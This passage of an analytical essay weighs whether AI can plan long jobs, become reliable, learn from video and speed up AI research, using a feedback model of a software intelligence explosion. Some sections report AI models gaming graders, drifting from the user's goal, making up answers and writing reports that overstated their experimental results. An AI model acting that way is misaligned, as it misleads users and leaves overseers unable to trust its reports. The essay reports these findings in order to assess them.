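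The strongest evidence against that comes from mathematics. A long proof is a nested plan, because a theorem depends on intermediate results that depend on further results. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpöge, which the Lean community has certified, needed steps that were not available on any website. Engineering therefore seems to be improving planning on a computer, although no one has solved hierarchical planning as a separate problem.

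Agents still lose track of what they are doing on long jobs. Riemer and Peter of the University of Sydney point out that an agent's goal exists only as text that the software feeds back to the model at every step. When the history gets too long, the software has to summarize it, and the plan loses any instruction that the summary omits. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, agents worked in web apps where each action changed the situation for the next. Learning from experience helped on both short and long chains of actions, but success still fell as the chains got longer.

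Even an agent that remembers its instructions may misread them. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. He says "mission creep" is common, and that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. Better memory wouldn't fix this, because the model is pursuing the wrong goal from the start.

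### Learning from video

A language model predicts the next token by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 of them. It can't give a probability to every possible next frame of a video, because there are too many. Even a black-and-white picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible versions, a number with more than 1,200 digits.

Predicting each pixel separately avoids that list but produces blurry pictures. Suppose a car is equally likely to turn left or right, so a certain pixel will be either white (1) or black (0). If the system predicts white, it is wrong half the time, and its average squared error is 0.5. If it predicts grey (0.5), the average is 0.25. Training to reduce this error therefore favours a picture with two faint cars, a scene that will never occur. Video generators avoid this by producing one possible future at a time, but they still use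 a lot of computation on details such as the exact movement of leaves.

Yann LeCun's alternative is to predict a summary of the next frame. One network, the encoder, turns each frame into a short list of numbers that might capture where the car is and how fast it is moving. Another network, the predictor, tries to work out the next list from the current one. Training reduces

| predictor(encoder(now)) − encoder(next) |²

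The encoder can leave out the leaves because the formula doesn't require it to reproduce them. But if the encoder gives the same list for every frame, the prediction is always perfect and the system has learned nothing. Developers have to prevent this, for example by adding a penalty when different scenes get the same list.

Watching alone may not be enough, however good the summaries are. A system that only watches might notice that people open umbrellas when it rains without learning that opening an umbrella doesn't cause rain. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes a March 2026 paper in which LeCun, Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik propose combining learning by observation with learning by action, with a third component to decide when to use each.

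LeCun's approach has produced a robot that can move objects it has never seen before, but rival methods are also improving. The roboticist interviewed by Scientific American had expected that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, after more demonstrations. A person had operated the robot by remote control hundreds of times, so the recordings, unlike ordinary web video, included the movements that led to each result.

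General-purpose language models also do well in simpler robotics tests. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on a trial benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that measures how well such models understand, plan and act in the physical world. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can now do most of the benchmark's basic tasks, so the firm is adding harder ones.

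Epoch AI is more cautious about what robot demonstrations prove, because most show a robot tuned for one task in one setting. The robots are also typically three to ten times slower than people, although they can make up for much of that by working 20 hours a day. Of the advances on the critics' lists, learning from ordinary video is the most likely to need a new principle.

### Why 99% is not enough

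If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the job, its chance of finishing 100 steps correctly is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has about a 90% chance of completing a 100-step task without error, and at 99.99% per step the chance is 99%. This is why an agent can do very well in a short demonstration and still be useless for a long job. The same arithmetic applies to task length. A model that completes 12-hour tasks half the time, and is equally likely to go wrong in any hour, would complete four-hour tasks about 79% of the time. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes.

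Checking each step can make an agent much more reliable without improving the model. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in one of every hundred steps, a test catches 90% of those mistakes, and the agent repeats any step that fails the test. About one mistake per thousand steps then gets through, so the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake rises from 37% to about 90%.

Where no test exists, three copies of the model could do each step, with the majority answer used. If their mistakes are independent, at least two copies are wrong on about 0.03% of steps, and the chance of getting all 100 steps right rises to 97%. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the mistakes are ones that all three copies make, the chance rises only to about 60%, and if all of them are, voting doesn't help.

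An agent can also avoid mistakes by noticing when it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis measures this by asking factual questions and looking only at those the model fails to answer correctly. The "hallucination rate" is the share of these on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or an admission that it didn't know. These are some of the autumn 2026 results, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and the firm's November report:

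| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

Suppose a job depends on two facts that the agent doesn't know. If the agent makes up an answer 59% of the time when it doesn't know, it has an 83% chance of making up at least one of them. At a rate of 4%, the chance is about 8%, and an agent that admits it doesn't know can look the answer up.

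The most knowledgeable model isn't necessarily the most reliable. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, but its overall score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply that it answered only about 59% correctly, but only about 5% wrongly.

Such large differences in rates among leading models suggest that guessing depends heavily on how a company trains its model, so the other companies could probably reduce it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut its rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. But the rate rose to 59% with the next version of Astra. Part of that rise may come from the test, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October. Even so, this doesn't look like steady progress towards the 99.99% reliability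 that long jobs require.

Engineering is therefore improving reliability wherever mistakes are easy to detect. The case for a new principle is strongest where the model misinterprets the task, because checks by the model or its copies will miss the error. How much reliability matters depends on the work. A 37% success rate would be unacceptable for a pharmacist filling prescriptions, but a research team that ran a 100-step experiment five times at that rate would have a 90% chance of at least one success, provided the failures were independent and the team could tell which run had worked.

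## Whether AI can make the missing breakthroughs itself

Research teams can tolerate failed attempts, so AI could do a lot of research before it is reliable enough for most other jobs. The earlier estimate of 24.5 years for six missing advances assumed they would arrive at their usual pace. If AI made research ten times faster, they would take about two and a half years. Even if they had to come one after another, they would take six years instead of 60. So Kokotajlo and Patel can accept much of the critics' list and still expect superintelligence within a few years.

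To make the missing breakthroughs itself, AI has to speed up the search for new ideas as well as the coding and testing. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

### A model of AI improving AI

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips. Let *S* be the efficiency of its AI software, meaning how much AI work it gets from each chip, and let *R* be the total research effort that has gone into that software so far. If both start at 1, then

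*S* = *R*^*r*

where *r*, the returns to research, is the number of times *S* doubles for each doubling of *R*. If *r* is 2, doubling the total research makes the software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, it makes the software only 1.4 times as efficient.

While people do the research, *R* grows at a rate that depends on how many of them there are. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. In suitable units of time,

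d*R*/d*t* = *S* = *R*^*r*

To double *S*, the company must multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But the company also has twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long as the last.

At *r* = 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research and takes 0.71 times as long. At *r* = 0.8, it needs 2.38 times as much and takes 1.19 times as long. These are the results if the first doubling takes a year:

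| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1,023 years | Infinite |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years | Infinite |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 years | Infinite |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

Above 1, growth is hyperbolic, like von Foerster's population curve. At exactly 1 it is exponential, and below 1 it continues but keeps slowing down.

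Physical limits would eventually stop the doublings, so the time needed for ten of them is more informative than the time for an infinite number. Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times as efficient. Raising *r* from 0.8 to 1.2 crosses the threshold for an explosion, but it only shortens the wait for ten doublings from 25 years to about six. The length of the first doubling matters just as much. If it took a month instead of a year, ten doublings would take about two years even at *r* = 0.8.

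### Estimates of *r*

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how much effort has gone into a field with how much more efficient its software has become. If effort doubled three times while efficiency doubled four times, *r* would be about 1.3. Based on such evidence, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

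*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are wide and include values below it. The data are also poor, because nobody knows how much effort went into each algorithm, and researchers' computing power grew along with their numbers. This makes it hard to tell from the historical record what many more researchers would achieve with the same chips, and the model depends on this. An AI company could find out more by giving similar teams different amounts of computing power and comparing their progress.

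Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If the first doubling took a year, the third would take eight years with *r* at 0.4, while with *r* at 3.6 infinitely many doublings would take two and a half years in total. The paper also allows for an initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and for a limit on how efficient software can become. It gives about a 60% chance that the explosion would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

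A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version worried that readers would mistake its formal presentation for evidence. Half of the inputs to one estimate, for example, were guesses from five employees of AI companies. The criticism is fair. The model is useful for working out what a given value of *r* would lead to, but not for finding that value.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for an intelligence explosion depends on assumptions about growth that have too little support. He says a claim this extraordinary needs very strong evidence, and that the evidence from other fields counts against it. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. Drug companies and agricultural scientists, for example, have had to spend more and more for the same amount of progress.

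The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper uses Moore's law as an example, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

In about 45 years, the number of transistors doubled roughly 22 times, while research effort doubled just over four times. In the feedback model, this makes *r* about 5, a high value, even though ideas about chips clearly got harder to find. If every doubling of transistors had also automatically doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated dramatically.

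The economy as a whole gives the opposite result. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* cites another finding by Bloom's team, that the number of researchers has grown to 23 times its 1930 level but the economy has not grown any faster. Research effort therefore doubled about four and a half times. If new technology raised productivity by 1.5% a year over 85 years, productivity doubled slightly less than twice, so *r* was about 0.4.

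Research got harder in both cases, yet one value of *r* is far above the threshold and the other is far below it. Thorstad's examples therefore show that returns diminish, but not that AI software has an *r* below 1. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* makes the related point that growth depends on the balance between how hard ideas are to find and our increasing ability to find them.

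Thorstad's stronger point is that a gain in efficiency need not be a gain in intelligence. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. In the model, a thousandfold gain in efficiency might only mean a thousand times as many AI researchers, each no more intelligent than before. They would get a lot of work done, but a thousand average chess players together don't play as well as a grandmaster.

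### The shortage of chips

Ege Erdil's main objection to a software explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use scarce computing power. If an AI company suddenly had a million AI researchers, most of them would be waiting for the same chips.

To include this in the model, suppose that doubling the number of researchers without adding chips multiplies the research they get done by 2^*α*, where *α* is less than 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − *α*) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if *r* times *α* is more than 1. If *α* = 0.5 and *r* = 1.2, the value that produced an explosion in the simple model, each doubling takes 1.26 times as long as the one before, so progress slows down.

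Eth and Davidson reply, in a LessWrong summary of *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that better algorithms have also reduced the compute each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency doubles the number of experiments the same chips can run, the number of experiments keeps pace with the number of researchers, and the original equation applies again.

This works well for experiments on small models. But some methods behave differently at full size, and a company can't run more tests that use all its chips just because its software has improved. How much this matters depends on how often the results of small experiments hold at full size.

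Training a new model from scratch also takes months, which could hold up each round of improvement. The abstract of Eth and Davidson's paper mentions possible ways round this. For example, a company whose training became four times as efficient could halve the length of the next run and train a model with the equivalent of twice as much computing power. If the first run took four months and each later one took half as long as the last, the whole series would take only eight months. In each round, the company would use one of the two doublings in efficiency to save time and the other to improve the model.

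*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026 by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives new evidence on how much AI progress depends on chips. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders had usually overestimated how many it used.

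IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* reports some of Kaplan's comparisons of OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and o1 scored 142.5. o1 scored higher because reinforcement learning had taught it to reason step by step. At the usual 14 points a year, the gain from that one change of method equals about thirteen months of progress. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either model but scored only 137.

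These figures support Forethought's view that software can improve a great deal without larger and larger pretraining runs. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because a company may run thousands of experiments to find a good training method and then need relatively little computing power to train the final model. Kaplan's evidence doesn't show how fast algorithms would improve if the company stopped getting new chips.

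METR's investigation of Anthropic found no sign that a lack of algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would prevent further progress over the following 12 months. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR wasn't confident in this finding because its view of these limits had changed several times. Anthropic removed the analysis of these limits from the public report. Because Anthropic keeps adding chips, the finding doesn't settle whether an intelligence explosion could happen without more chips.

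### Electricity and data

Electricity mainly limits the larger intelligence explosions that need new chips, because a power station takes years to build. An explosion in software alone could use existing data centres. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario in which shortages of energy and chips halt the current trend. Anthropic thinks this unlikely because progress hasn't flattened. That is only modest reassurance, since a company can grow at full speed until it runs out of power.

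A shortage of data could slow a software explosion more directly. Text from the web is growing slowly, so developers increasingly need tasks that a model can practise and a computer can score. AI could remove much of the problem by creating good tasks itself, but it isn't yet good at this. OpenAI's agents succeeded on only 29% of assignments to build environments for training and evaluating models, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026).

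### How much research AI already does

AI companies began publishing figures on this in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. It varied widely with the kind of work:

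| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. The figures understate the improvement if staff handed over harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned to avoid the agents' weak spots. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

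In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. El Colombiano's *Anthropic revela cómo mide el riesgo* reports that this is one of three measures of the pace of AI development that the company now proposes. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so the trend is probably more trustworthy than the exact percentage.

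Neither figure shows how much faster the companies are making better models. METR tried to measure this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the report that led the AI Futures Project to revise its dates. METR estimated a roughly twofold acceleration, based partly on Anthropic's benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI had helped mainly as an assistant, and METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

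In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this very weak evidence. A METR trial from early 2025 supports that caution. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. As Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes, they thought AI had made them 20% more productive, when it had actually slowed them down by 19%. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may be no better at judging how much time the tools save them.

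Even an accurate twelvefold gain could produce a much smaller gain for the company. Suppose AI makes people 12 times as fast at a share *p* of the work and doesn't affect the rest. The overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/12)

If *p* is about 45%, the formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.7, which is the AI Futures Project's estimate for Anthropic. Even if AI did that 45% of the work instantly, the speed-up would be only about 1.8. Most of any further gain would have to come from work that AI hasn't yet made faster, such as checking code, which is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder.

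To estimate the value of AI without asking people how much time it saves, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what share of their team they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40%. This implies that 60 people with agents are worth at least 100 without them, a productivity gain of about 1.7 times. That is far below 12, but it comes from a different company and measures the value of labour rather than the pace of progress.

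### Choosing the experiments

AI that writes code quickly still needs someone to decide what the code should test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning up to August, though researchers used them at every stage of their work.

Anthropic's Claude is getting better at choosing the next step in research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose what to do next at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

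Jaffe and Sherburn tested the skill more thoroughly in *TasteVal* (October 2026), using eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent always ran the experiments, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. They recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as those attempts. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

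This is the best available reply to Erdil. If AI needs less than half as much computing power to reach the same conclusion, a company can more than double its useful experiments without buying more chips. The doubling can't continue for long, though, because even a perfect researcher has to run the experiments that decide the question. In these tasks, the AI also worked toward a goal someone else had chosen. OpenAI's researchers still thought they were better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, although one of them was not at all sure this would last.

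### Inventing a new method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence that models can invent one.

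Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) reached a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions from other scientists' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but those scientists rejected both results.

These small tests cover only three problems, and newer models have since replaced the ones that took Epoch's test without having seen the answer. But OpenAI's staff describe something similar in their own work, saying that people came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all of the main ideas. Some pretraining specialists said they had developed parts of the design together with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown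 Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly summarises METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training without people.

AI has had original ideas in other areas, such as the core of Claude's algorithm for 3-SAT. If it fails to invent training methods, a general inability to produce anything new is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

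The difference may be partly due to money, since testing a bad idea costs far more in AI training than in mathematics. Suppose one in 500 ideas for a new training method is good. If a fair test costs $100,000, finding the good one will cost about $50 million on average, which a leading AI company could easily afford. If the idea works only in a full-sized model and each test costs $100 million, the search will cost about $50 billion. AI might therefore find improvements that show up in small models long before it finds a new paradigm that works only in full-sized ones.

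A new paradigm also requires somebody to pursue an idea while the existing method still gives better results. Researchers worked on neural networks for decades while other methods did better. A benchmark that rewards the highest score after a few days can't test for this judgement, and nobody has published a test that does.

People developed the first reasoning models, the most recent big change in method, before AI was doing much research by itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that capabilities accelerated on three of four measures and attributed this to reasoning models. Their success shows how much one new method can add, but it is not evidence that AI can find the next one.

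AI could still shorten the wait without having any of the key ideas. Suppose half the time between breakthroughs is spent finding the right idea and half testing it and making it work. If AI did only the second half ten times faster, the average wait for all six missing advances would fall from 24.5 years to about 13.5. Faster testing would probably also lead to ideas sooner, because researchers often get them from experiments with unexpected results. But AI would have to speed up both halves tenfold for the wait to fall to two and a half years, and so far there is much better evidence that it can do this for testing than for finding ideas.
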